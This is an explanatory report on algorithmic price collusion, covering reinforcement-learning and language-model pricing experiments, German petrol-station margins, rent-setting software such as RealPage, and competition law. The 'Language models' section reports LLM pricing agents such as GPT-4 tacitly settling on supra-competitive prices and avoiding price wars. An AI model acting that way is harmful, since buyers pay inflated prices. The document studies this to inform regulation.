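Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that two newer learning methods generally settled closer to the competitive price than Q-learning with a table, an older method, across three types of market. Both newer methods use neural networks. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a network that estimates its values, while proximal policy optimisation adjusts the pricing policy directly in small steps. Both also quickly outperformed Q-learning programs that had already finished training, and prices tended to be more competitive when the two newer methods faced each other.

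This is not a general guarantee, since Banerjee's deep-learning sellers settled well above the competitive price. But the results of Deng and colleagues do rule out the simple argument that if a basic algorithm can collude, a more sophisticated one must be more dangerous.

### Language models

A large language model needs no training in the market, so the objection about slow learning does not apply to it. Companies have also begun to use generative AI for pricing, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024).

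Their experiment put two language-model sellers in the standard market for 300 periods, equivalent to about three days of setting a price every 15 minutes. In each period, each seller's model received its goal, its unit cost, an upper limit on sensible prices and the results of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices. It also received the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period. The models were not given the demand formula or told that the rival was software, and they could communicate only through prices.

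Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore. The first added an instruction to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The second mentioned "risky or aggressive options" and included the information that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs of each prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4, both led to prices above the competitive level. The second prompt produced an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 periods, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The first produced much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. The second prompt's extra information about undercutting does not explain the difference, because model outputs under the first prompt also stated, in 20 out of 20 trials, that undercutting would increase sales.

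When one seller used the first prompt and the other used the second, the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more. An owner could therefore gain by rewriting the instructions, although both sellers would earn less if both owners did so. A third prompt stated a preference for earlier profits over later ones, which should make collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed, at 1.685. This is a weak test of impatience, because even a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 prefers earlier profits.

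The models' written plans offer some evidence about why prices stayed high. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Deleting the insights might itself have changed prices, but planting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered them by 0.038, so the written reasoning does influence the price. The effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation.

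There is less evidence that the models punished price cuts. After a rival's price fell by 0.10, sellers with the first prompt lowered their own by an average of about 0.01 in the next period, and sellers with the second prompt by about 0.002. These responses are far weaker than the Q-learning programs' response to a forced cut. However, the figures for language models come from ordinary price movements, and a large, deliberate cut might have provoked a stronger response.

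Researchers have since tested newer models, with very different results:

| Source | Model | Market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, February 2026 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | Two sellers, first prompt | Average price 1.79, median 1.72 |
| *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Two sellers, both prompts | Above the competitive price in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second |
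| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Two sellers, four possible prices | Mostly competitive with no earlier history; near the monopoly profit after some histories |
| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four sellers | Collusion index 0.79 |
| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Four sellers | Collusion index 0.72 |
| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | DeepSeek Flash | Four sellers | Collusion index 0.24 |
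| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | GPT-5 nano | Four sellers | No collusion; prices drifted above the monopoly price |

The GPT-5.2 result shows that a newer model can also set high prices. The average profit in those runs corresponds to an index of about 0.43, lower than the average price would suggest, probably because some sellers charged unequal or excessive prices. Luo and colleagues used a prompt similar to the original one and could not reproduce the 2024 findings with the newer models they tried without giving them a history of earlier play. The histories that led to collusion came from games against cooperative opponents, such as one that copies its rival's last move.

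Small differences in the set-up can matter as much as the model. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, sellers could charge no more than the monopoly price, and GPT-5 nano went almost straight to the competitive price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, sellers could charge anything up to 5, and the same model drifted above the monopoly price. The four-seller experiments also used each provider's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so they are a poor guide to how those companies' strongest models would behave.

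The mixed markets provide the best test so far of whether sellers need the same software to collude. Taken together, they were not significantly less collusive than markets where all four sellers used the same model. Mixed markets that included Gemini had higher profits than one would expect from the single-model results for Gemini and its partner, while those that included Claude had lower profits than expected. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop prices from settling in any market. Once prices had settled, the Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so reliable punishment does not seem to have kept their prices high.

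### Breaking a threat or correcting an error

The cause of high prices affects which remedies can work. Suppose both sellers in the two-price market charge 1.925, and a regulator forces one of them to charge 1.473 for a single period. That seller gains 0.030 in that period. If both sellers follow win-stay, lose-shift, both charge the low price in the next period and the seller loses 0.115, so the cut is unprofitable. If the rival has never learned what a low price would earn, it may stay at 1.925, and the first seller could gain 0.030 in every period by continuing to undercut.

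When the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, a remedy has to make undercutting profitable, for example by hiding price cuts from rivals or protecting the sales of the seller that makes them. Neither approach addresses high prices caused by a learning error. The programs that Hansen and colleagues studied never used their rival's prices, so banning the use of those prices would have changed nothing. To correct the error, the programs would have needed to experiment at different times or learn what other prices would have earned. Sellers might not want this correction, because the error raises both sellers' profits. Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified".

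A remedy for one cause can also make the other worse. A longer exploration phase gives a program more chances to discover that undercutting is profitable, but in the two-price simulations by den Boer and colleagues it also gave sellers time to find win-stay, lose-shift. The share of collusive pairs rose from 1% with the shortest exploration phase to more than half with the longest. Restricting information can backfire too. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let their programs respond only to their own past prices, the programs learned simpler policies, and in some versions of the market these kept prices high even against unfamiliar rivals.

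## What do petrol stations and other real markets show?

Simulations can show that pricing software is able to keep prices high, but not that it does so in real markets. Testing that requires detailed price data and a way to tell which sellers use the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where they could see prices but had to infer which stations used pricing software. They conclude that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

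Getting from raw prices to that conclusion takes several steps, and each adds some uncertainty. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain the steps in detail in a working-paper version with the same title, and the figures below come from that version unless another is named.

### Inferring the software from the prices

German petrol stations must report each price change to a public database within a minute. Assad and colleagues used the reports of 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. For each station, they averaged the weekday price of E5, the most common petrol, between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. They subtracted taxes and the wholesale price at the nearest of eight refinery and storage areas. The remaining margin averaged 8.3 cents a litre, on a pump price of about €1.36. They had no sales figures, so they could not measure profits.

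According to a trade magazine, learning software became available to German stations in the summer of 2017, but nobody published a list of buyers. The researchers therefore looked for the week of the sharpest break in each of three measures of a station's behaviour: the number of price changes per day, their average size, and the time the station took to respond to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About one in five stations (3,323) met this test, and more than half of their breaks fell in the spring or summer of 2017.

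The changes in behaviour were fairly modest. Stations with a break in the first measure went from six price changes a day to nine. Response times fell from 64 minutes to 54, which is still slow for software whose suppliers promise rapid reactions. Breaks were also common, with 13,133 stations having a significant one in at least one measure. Requiring two breaks at about the same time removes many false alarms, but anything else that altered price-setting in mid-2017 could have caused the same breaks. The test also misses stations that bought software before 2016, because their behaviour had already changed when the data began.

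### Using the brand's decision

In 2016, before pricing software arrived, the stations that would later adopt it were already in denser areas and faced more competition than those that wouldn't. When Assad and colleagues compared margins before and after adoption, allowing for fixed differences between stations and between months, they found almost no effect. They argue that this comparison is misleading because a station may adopt in response to local conditions that also affect its margin. For example, if a manager buys software when a price war begins, the war's effect on margins would make the software look useless.

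Their solution was an instrumental variable, something that influences whether a station adopts the software but affects its margin only through adoption. They used the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted. Brand headquarters can pay for equipment and training, and they presumably don't choose software to suit the conditions in one postal code.

When the share of a brand's other stations with the software rises by 10 percentage points, a station becomes about 6.5 points more likely to adopt it. The estimates imply that the station's margin rises by about 0.052 cents a litre on average. If the brand's decision affects margins only through adoption, the whole increase must come from the extra adopters, so the effect per adopter is 0.052/0.065 = 0.8 cents a litre.

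For markets with two stations, the researchers combined the two brands' adoption shares. If 30% of one brand's other stations and 20% of the other's have adopted, the instrument for "both adopted" is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and for "only one adopted" it is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. None of the five largest brands passed 40% by the end of 2018, so for two stations from those brands the "both adopted" instrument never exceeded 0.16. The estimated effect of both stations adopting therefore relies on differences between fairly low probabilities.

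The method fails if a brand's headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its general pricing strategy. Assad and colleagues repeated the analysis using a randomly chosen other brand's adoption share and found no effect. That makes a nationwide trend an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out another change within the same brand.

### One adopter or two

A market in this study is a postal code. Of the 5,781 in the data, 2,094 had one station and 1,307 had two. The ranges in the table follow from the standard errors that Assad and colleagues report.

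| Who adopted | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any station | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| A station alone in its postal code | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| A station with competitors in its postal code | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One of two stations | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both of two stations | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The estimated benefit for stations without local rivals is small and could well be zero, although they should also have benefited if the software merely tracked wholesale costs or predicted demand better. In two-station markets, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre when both stations adopted the software, or 38% of the 8.4 cents that stations earned where neither did. Drivers also pay value added tax on the higher margin, so pump prices rose by about 4 cents per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Adoption by only one station had no measurable effect. This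 resembles Werner's laboratory result, in which prices in two-seller markets rose only when software set both.

These estimates support the direction of the effect better than its size. The increase for two adopters could be from 10% to 66%. Only about 100 of the two-station markets ended up with two adopters. In about 30 of those, both stations seemed to adopt in the same month, so one may only have been reacting to the other, but leaving those 30 out made little difference. The contrast between stations with and without rivals is also uncertain, because the range for isolated stations includes the 0.9 cents estimated for the others. Some "isolated" stations may have had a rival just across a postal boundary, but the main results held when the researchers defined markets by one-kilometre circles instead.

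### Why the published figures differ

Articles about this study quote increases of 28%, 38% and "almost 40%" for markets where every station adopted. The three figures come from different stages of the same project. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) gave the lowest figure in a September draft. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarised the accepted journal article in a shorter piece that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

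| Version | Evidence required to count as an adopter | Average increase in margins | Increase where all stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Two of three breaks within eight weeks | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| January 2021 | Two of three breaks within four weeks | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted article | Two of four breaks within four weeks | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

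The first draft used prices for E10 petrol, and the second used prices for E5, which contains less ethanol. The accepted article dropped the size of price changes as a marker and added two others, which measure how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and to local weather. It also included three-station markets. Its figures are about 15% on average and almost 40% where all stations adopted. However, a notice for a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30% for the same two- and three-station markets.

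The 28% figure lies well inside the uncertainty around the 38% figure, so the gap between them matters less than it seems. The estimates differed more when the researchers used the availability of fast internet, which cloud-based software needs, as the instrument instead of the brand's decision. In the September 2020 draft, this made the estimated effect of adoption on margins about five times as large. Both instruments give an estimated increase, but a fivefold difference is a good reason not to treat any one percentage as settled.

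### A delay of about a year

In markets where both stations adopted the software, the estimated increase in margins grew over time, from 0.6 cents during the first six months to 1.2 cents during the next six and 3.9 cents after that. Only the last figure is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. An official who compared margins in the six months before and after adoption would probably have concluded that the software was harmless.

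Assad and colleagues see the delay as evidence that the algorithms gradually learned to collude tacitly, as Q-learning programs do in simulations. But the time scales are hard to reconcile. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year, while Calvano and colleagues' programs took at least 400,000 periods to settle. If petrol software did learn to keep prices high within a year, it must have learned much faster than those programs, or its suppliers must have trained it beforehand.

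People could also have caused the delay. Managers may have needed months to trust the software or adjust its settings. Human cartels can also be slow to raise prices. Assad and colleagues cite vitamin producers who took several years to do so after they began to collude. The figure for the later period also comes from relatively few markets, because most adoption dates are in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018.

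### Did the stations learn to punish price cuts?

The researchers looked for changes in behaviour that might explain the higher margins. After both stations adopted, the probability that one would answer the other's price cut with its own cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. The probability of following a price *rise* did not increase. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper of the two on about 10% of days, and this undercutting practically disappeared once both had adopted. (For markets more than a year after adoption, the estimated fall is 21 points, which is impossible from a starting point of 10% and indicates how rough these later estimates are.)

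A seller has little reason to cut its price if a rival will match the cut at once. In the two-seller example, undercutting the monopoly price is profitable only while the rival keeps its price unchanged. Once the rival matches the lower price of 1.662, each seller earns 0.293, less than the 0.3375 it earned before the cut. The rival doesn't have to go below that price to discourage the cut.

But software doesn't need to learn this response, because a programmer can write "match any cut within five minutes" in a single line. Shell, one of Germany's two largest petrol brands, introduced something similar in 2015, when it promised loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Assad and colleagues cite two studies that found average prices rose soon afterwards. Their own results stayed the same when they left out markets with Shell stations, so the promise doesn't explain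 them. But other stations could have used a similar rule.

The higher prices might also have begun as a learning error. Assad and colleagues argue against this, because software that had failed to learn to compete would have set high margins from the start and lowered them as it improved. Their argument is not conclusive, since the programs in simulations by Hansen and colleagues started with no information and learned to set high prices. The quicker response to price cuts, but not to price rises, is better evidence against a simple error.

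Nobody outside the industry knows how the software worked. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted a program from the Danish company a2i Systems. A trade magazine had also reported that the program was on sale in Germany, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it was never active there. The company's published description is of a neural network that predicts outcomes from prices, sales, traffic and other data. It doesn't mention exploration, and a program that only predicts its rivals' behaviour and picks the most profitable price for the moment should not, in theory, be able to reach a collusive outcome. But the description also suggests that the program plans prices ahead, which would make coordination easier. It is also unclear whether competing stations bought from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol-pricing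 software to find out. A list of customers and start dates would also replace the weakest step of the study by Assad and colleagues. The researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands they name.

Sceptics doubt that software changes much. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2025), in *ICLE Comments on Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, argue that it amplifies tendencies a market already has, so markets prone to tacit collusion remain a problem and competitive ones stay competitive. Their think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, has supported the defendants in two American cases about hotel-pricing software. Petrol fits their description of a vulnerable market, with similar products, few local rivals and prices that everyone can see, which is a good reason not to assume an increase of 38% in, say, online clothing.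 But the German study compares markets of the same kind with and without the software, and drivers pay the difference even if the market was already vulnerable.

### When speed is enough

Pricing algorithms can lead to high prices in real markets without learning, and even when a rival lacks similar software. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models sellers that reprice at different speeds. A seller that can change its price only once a week knows that a low price would win few extra buyers, because a faster rival would soon lower its own. The slow seller therefore charges more. The fast seller undercuts it slightly but still charges more than the competitive price.

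The two-seller example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose seller 2 has to set its price first and keep it, and seller 1 then charges whatever earns it the most. Seller 2 does best at about 1.64, and seller 1 replies with about 1.545, both well above the competitive price of 1.473. Seller 2's profit rises from 0.223 to 0.237 and seller 1's to 0.295, which makes the collusion index about 0.38. Each seller charges its most profitable price given its rival's technology, and neither has threatened or punished the other.

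Brown and MacKay compared this model with the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within hours, one did so daily and two weekly, and the faster retailers tended to be cheaper. The model implies that average prices were about 5% higher than if all five had set them simultaneously. In their explanation, fast, automatic responses to rivals' prices are enough to cause this, even if the software follows fixed rules and the retailers do not share a software supplier. The 5% estimate depends on the model, though, because nobody observed the same retailers without their pricing technology.

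A legal article, *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022), concludes for regulators that a single firm with better software can start a general rise in prices, even in a competitive market. The German data do not fit this explanation well. If it applied there, margins should have risen when only one of two stations adopted the software, but Assad and colleagues found no significant change at the stations whose rivals had adopted it. Petrol stations without the software already changed their prices several times a day, so the difference in speed may have been too small to matter.

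Fixed rules can also produce pricing that looks much more like coordination. The economist Leon Musolff studied third-party sellers on Amazon that use repricing software. Most of them undercut the cheapest rival, which should drive prices down quickly. But some also set the software to raise the price back up at regular times, often at night, when few people are buying. Rivals' undercutting rules then set prices just below the new level, and the next round of cuts started from there.

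Klein's simulated sellers moved in similar cycles, but whichever seller raised its price first lost sales. A seller that raises its price overnight loses fewer. On Amazon, people chose the rules and the software only carried them out, so these cycles can arise without a learning algorithm or a common supplier, although many sellers do buy their software from the same few companies. Restricting only "self-learning" software would therefore not stop the cycles. Sellers would still adapt, since anyone who sees that a nightly price rise works can add one to the settings.

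Such simple tools are widespread. Manne and colleagues cite a 2017 European Commission inquiry, which found that 49% of retailers tracked their competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used software to do it.

### When sellers share a supplier

American landlords often take rent recommendations from the same software company, and much of the evidence on shared suppliers comes from their market. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim collected information on which property managers used the software and combined it with rents from 2005 to 2019, so unlike the German researchers, they did not have to infer adoption from prices.

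Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with the software raised rents more when demand was strong and lowered them more when it was weak, which is what a better forecasting tool should do. They then used a model of tenants' choices to test whether each building was maximising its own profit or taking account of the profits of other users of the software. The second explanation fitted the rents better, and they estimated the resulting increase at about $25 a month per apartment.

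As with the allergy medicines, that figure depends on the model, especially on how readily tenants would move to another building. It also measures something different from the German estimate. A program that advises many competing landlords can use one building's rent when it recommends another's, so neither landlord has to learn how the other will react. The program may learn from data, but the shared supplier could coordinate rents even with software that does not learn. The supplier, RealPage, faced extensive litigation.

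Software can also coordinate buyers. Assad and colleagues cite research by Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti on online advertising, where competing advertisers often use the same intermediary to bid for them. Sharing an intermediary lowered the prices advertisers paid, at the expense of the platform selling the space.

In June 2026 a group of California drivers made a similar accusation about petrol. Their lawsuit, in federal court in Sacramento, names Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP and 7-Eleven among the defendants, who together run more than 1,700 stations in the state. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that the drivers allege the companies used software from Kalibrate, which adjusted prices automatically using confidential data the companies shared. They say this raised prices by as much as 22 cents a gallon for petrol and 33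 cents for diesel. The case is among the first under a new California law on shared pricing algorithms. The drivers also invoke the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, according to TechSpot's *Gas stations accused of using AI to inflate fuel prices* (2026).

These are allegations from a proposed class action that was newly filed in late June 2026, and no court had ruled on them at that point. The plaintiffs' figure of 22 cents a gallon (about 5.8 US cents a litre) is higher than the German estimate for two adopters, but it is their upper limit, not an average. Kalibrate has also had contracts with two petrol brands in Germany, according to Assad and colleagues, though nothing connects those contracts with the margins measured in their study.

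The two petrol cases also differ in what a rule would have to change. In Germany, the software could work with prices that every driver can look up, without competitors exchanging confidential data. The California drivers say a supplier pooled private information. If a court ordered the companies to stop sharing it, their software could still learn from the prices on every rival's forecourt sign.

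## What does the law already forbid or require?

Competition law mostly regulates how sellers arrive at their prices, rather than how high those prices are. In the earlier example, two sellers' Q-learning programs settled at 1.78, well above the competitive price. Suppose each seller has its own software, each program sees only posted prices, and nobody has communicated. As of December 2026, no American or European cartel law clearly forbids this. Most of the newer statutes and court settlements deal with competitors that send confidential data to the same software company, so they would not affect these sellers either.

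### The gap in cartel law

After *Twombly*, parallel prices alone do not establish a conspiracy under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American cartel statute, although courts can infer one from other circumstantial evidence. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) write in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that collusion without communication is not illegal under current legal theory.

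Article 101, the European Union's cartel prohibition, leaves a similar gap. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) reports that no EU or national authority had yet sanctioned companies for collusion that their self-learning algorithms reached on their own. Brambilla gives two reasons why the law has not prohibited tacit collusion. Authorities might punish sellers whose prices had merely moved in parallel, and tacit collusion seemed to be rare. The simulations weaken the second reason but not the first, because an honest competitor with higher costs might also charge 1.78. Brambilla wants courts to interpret Article 101 broadly enough to cover learned collusion.

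The legal position changes when a third party connects the sellers. In the *Eturas* case, an online booking platform capped the discounts that travel agencies could offer and announced the cap through its internal messaging system. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume the agencies knew about the cap and therefore hold them liable.

American courts have been less consistent. Las Vegas hotels defeated a class action over shared pricing software on appeal in August 2025, according to a report cited by the Cato Institute (2026). In July 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar case against Atlantic City hotels. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) lists the allegations that persuaded the judges: the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same,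 and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations. A plaintiff could not make the same allegations against the two sellers at 1.78, because they have no common platform and share no confidential data.

### What RealPage may still do

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The result is a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted. It contains the most detailed rules that any American court has applied to a pricing algorithm, but it binds only RealPage.

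The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate limits on running RealPage's software and on training it. When the software recommends a rent, it may not use non-public data from properties with a different owner, with one exception. If a building has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another landlord's data, but only from outside the same metropolitan area.

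Other landlords' data may be used for training only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. A one-year lease signed in March 2025 could enter the training data once it has ended. A longer lease would stay out until it expired or the copy of the database it came from was at least 16 months old, when the decree stops treating it as active. Even this older data may train only one model, which predicts whether tenants will renew after seeing an offer. No model may learn geographic differences finer than those between states, so none can use this data to learn what competitors charge in one city.

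RealPage also had to retrain its existing models under these limits within 180 days. Without that requirement, the restriction on running the software would have been much weaker, because a model that has learned from competitors' current rents can still reflect them after the supplier cuts off the data.

Other terms cover the software's recommendations. If the software limits how much a rent can rise in a day, it must limit daily decreases to the same percentage. Landlords must choose their own settings before the software can accept a recommendation automatically, and RealPage may not reward them for following its recommendations. The software may not lower the target number of leases, which would leave more apartments empty.

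Under RealPage's decree with the Justice Department, a court-appointed monitor can inspect the company's code and its records of how it trains its models and how they set rents. The monitor serves for three years, and the Department can add up to 18 months. For five years, the Department can also return to court if it decides that the decree has not fixed the alleged violations. This makes the decree unusually well suited to software that adapts, because the Department can ask for stricter terms after seeing how the retrained models behave. But it would have to show a reasonable probability that the original violations persist. Those violations concern shared data and aligned pricing, so high rents alone might not be enough.

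The decree still allows RealPage's software to use public data such as advertised rents, discounts and vacancies. The ban on using competitors' data to recommend a rent also doesn't cover information that a landlord enters about a competing building, but RealPage may not train its models on that information or pass it to other landlords.

### The landlords and the states

The Department has also settled with landlords. In July 2026 it proposed a decree for Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge's own pricing software may not use other companies' non-public data, however old, or combine data from different owners whose buildings Willow Bridge manages. If the company uses an outside supplier's software, it must obtain a certificate that the product complies or accept a monitor. It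 must also audit its own compliance every year.

This is stricter than the RealPage decree, but the definition of public data is broad. The US Department of Justice specifies in the proposed judgment that information does not become non-public just because a third party sells it by subscription. A data company could therefore collect advertised rents across a city and sell them to every landlord there.

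Nine states are continuing their own case against RealPage and three landlords. RealPage argued that the federal settlement had made the states' claims pointless, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The court refused to dismiss the case around the start of October 2026 (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). The states had already settled with Greystar and with LivCor, which agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' non-public data to set rents. New Jersey has a separate case, which a judge narrowed in March 2026, according to Multifamily Dive.

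Renters have recovered much more through a private lawsuit. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved the settlement. Unlike the decrees, which govern future rents, the settlement compensates renters for past ones. Both the lawsuit and the decrees depend on the allegation that landlords pooled confidential information through one supplier.

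### New statutes and bills

California's AB 325, which amends the Cartwright Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to every industry. It covers a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *State Legislation Increasingly Targets Pricing Technologies*, the law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and coercing another firm in connection with such an algorithm. It also makes it easier to bring a case by reducing what a plaintiff must allege at the start, according to ECJ's *Pooja S. Nair Examines California's New AI Pricing Law, AB 325* (2026).

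The two sellers in the example have separate programs, so AB 325 does not apply to them. Even if they had happened to buy the same program, a plaintiff would need to prove an agreement or coercion. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* also criticizes the law for missing high prices that firms reach through apparently independent decisions.

A second California bill, SB 295, would apply even without an agreement. It would prohibit a person from using or distributing a pricing algorithm that they know, or should know, incorporates competitors' non-public data. The bill had not become law by the end of July 2026, when the California Apartment Association (2026) and other groups wrote to oppose it.

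New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, covers only residential rents but may reach further than California's in one respect. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are written by AI, describes it as a ban on rent-setting algorithms that use competitors' data, and contrasts it with a narrower Connecticut law that allows publicly available information. If that is right, two New York landlords whose separate programs track each other's advertised rents could be breaking the law even if they never communicate. They could comply by using programs that learn only from their own buildings, but such programs can also settle on high prices, as Hansen and colleagues' programs did.

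Several cities, including San Francisco, Philadelphia and San Diego, have their own bans. San Francisco's ordinance defines the prohibited software by its use of competitors' non-public data, although Hartline and colleagues classify it as an outright ban on algorithmic rent-setting. Berkeley passed a ban too. RealPage sued before it took effect, and the city paused it until March 2026 to avoid the cost of litigation, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025).

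At the federal level, Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, S.232, in January 2025. It combines several kinds of rule:

- a ban on pricing algorithms that use competitors' non-public data or learned from it;
- a duty to tell buyers, before they pay, that an algorithm set or recommended the price, with penalties for companies that have at least $5 million in annual revenue;
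- a duty to report on pricing algorithms to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, the other federal competition agency;
- a legal presumption that certain algorithmic pricing results from an agreement.

PolicySoup's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* and PolicyRisk's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* summarise these provisions. The presumption would not have closed the gap in the 2024 version of the bill, because it applied only when direct competitors shared sensitive information through the algorithm, as DLA Piper's *The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act* (2024) explains. The two sellers share no such information. They would have to tell buyers about their software and might have to describe it to officials, but they could keep charging 1.78.

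PYMNTS reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee has not voted on the bill. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires companies to display a notice written by the government when they base prices on a customer's personal data. A seller that charges every customer the same price does not have to display the notice.

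### Powers that need no agreement

The UK's cartel prohibition, like Article 101, requires an agreement or concerted practice, and breaking it can cost a company up to 10% of its annual turnover. But the CMA can also open a market investigation, which examines whether competition is working across a whole market. In its March 2026 statement, the CMA says such an investigation may let it remedy the effects of coordination without establishing that the companies reached any understanding, tacit or explicit.

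The two sellers at 1.78 could therefore face a British remedy even if neither had done anything illegal. After a market investigation, the authority cannot fine them for past prices, but it can change how the market works in future. It would have to check prices again once the programs had adjusted to the remedy.

The CMA is also using its cartel powers to look for shared algorithms, and it screens markets for signs of algorithmic collusion. It now offers leniency to companies that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and rewards of up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels. Leniency and rewards depend on somebody knowing about the collusion, and there may not be anyone who knows when two programs have learned to collude.

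The EU's ban on abuse of a dominant position, Article 102, doesn't require an agreement either, and several companies can hold a dominant position collectively. The European Commission's guidelines on exclusionary abuse, adopted in September 2026, reportedly treat shared pricing algorithms as relevant to collective dominance. The guidelines would be of limited use against the two sellers, because their programs are separate and the harm is that buyers pay too much, whereas exclusionary abuse means shutting out competitors. Holding a dominant position is also legal in itself.

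### Which measures would reach the two sellers?

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it acts on | Would it reach two separate programs that learn high prices alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | In force | Agreement | No |
| EU Article 101 and the UK cartel prohibition | In force | Agreement or concerted practice | Probably not |
| RealPage consent decree | Approved May 2026 | Shared supplier and data | No |
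| Willow Bridge consent decree | Proposed July 2026 | Data | No |
| California AB 325 | In force since January 2026 | Shared supplier, with agreement or coercion | No |
| California SB 295 | Still a bill in July 2026 | Non-public data | No |
| New York rent law | In force since December 2025 | Competitors' data | Possibly, if landlords' programs track each other's rents |
| Federal S.232 | In committee | Non-public data, disclosure and a presumption of agreement | Only through its disclosure and reporting duties |
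| UK market investigation | Available | Outcome | Yes |

Most of these measures restrict data or a shared supplier, because the American cases and bills grew out of rent-setting software. They fit the allegations against RealPage well but are poorly suited to the German petrol stations, because those stations' prices were already public.

### Is data the right target?

The economist Joseph Harrington has criticised these remedies even for software that competitors share. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites two of his articles, the later of which has "the solution is not restrictions on data sharing" in its title.

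The two-seller market shows why the law may be wrong to target data. Suppose one supplier advises both sellers but never lets confidential data pass between them. It can estimate demand from each client's own sales and the two posted prices. With a reasonable guess about costs, it can then recommend the monopoly price of 1.925 to both without breaking a ban on non-public data. Now suppose a second supplier pools all the confidential data but programs its software to maximise each seller's own current-period profit, given the other's price. It would recommend the competitive price of 1.473. Only the second supplier breaks the ban, although buyers are much better off with it.

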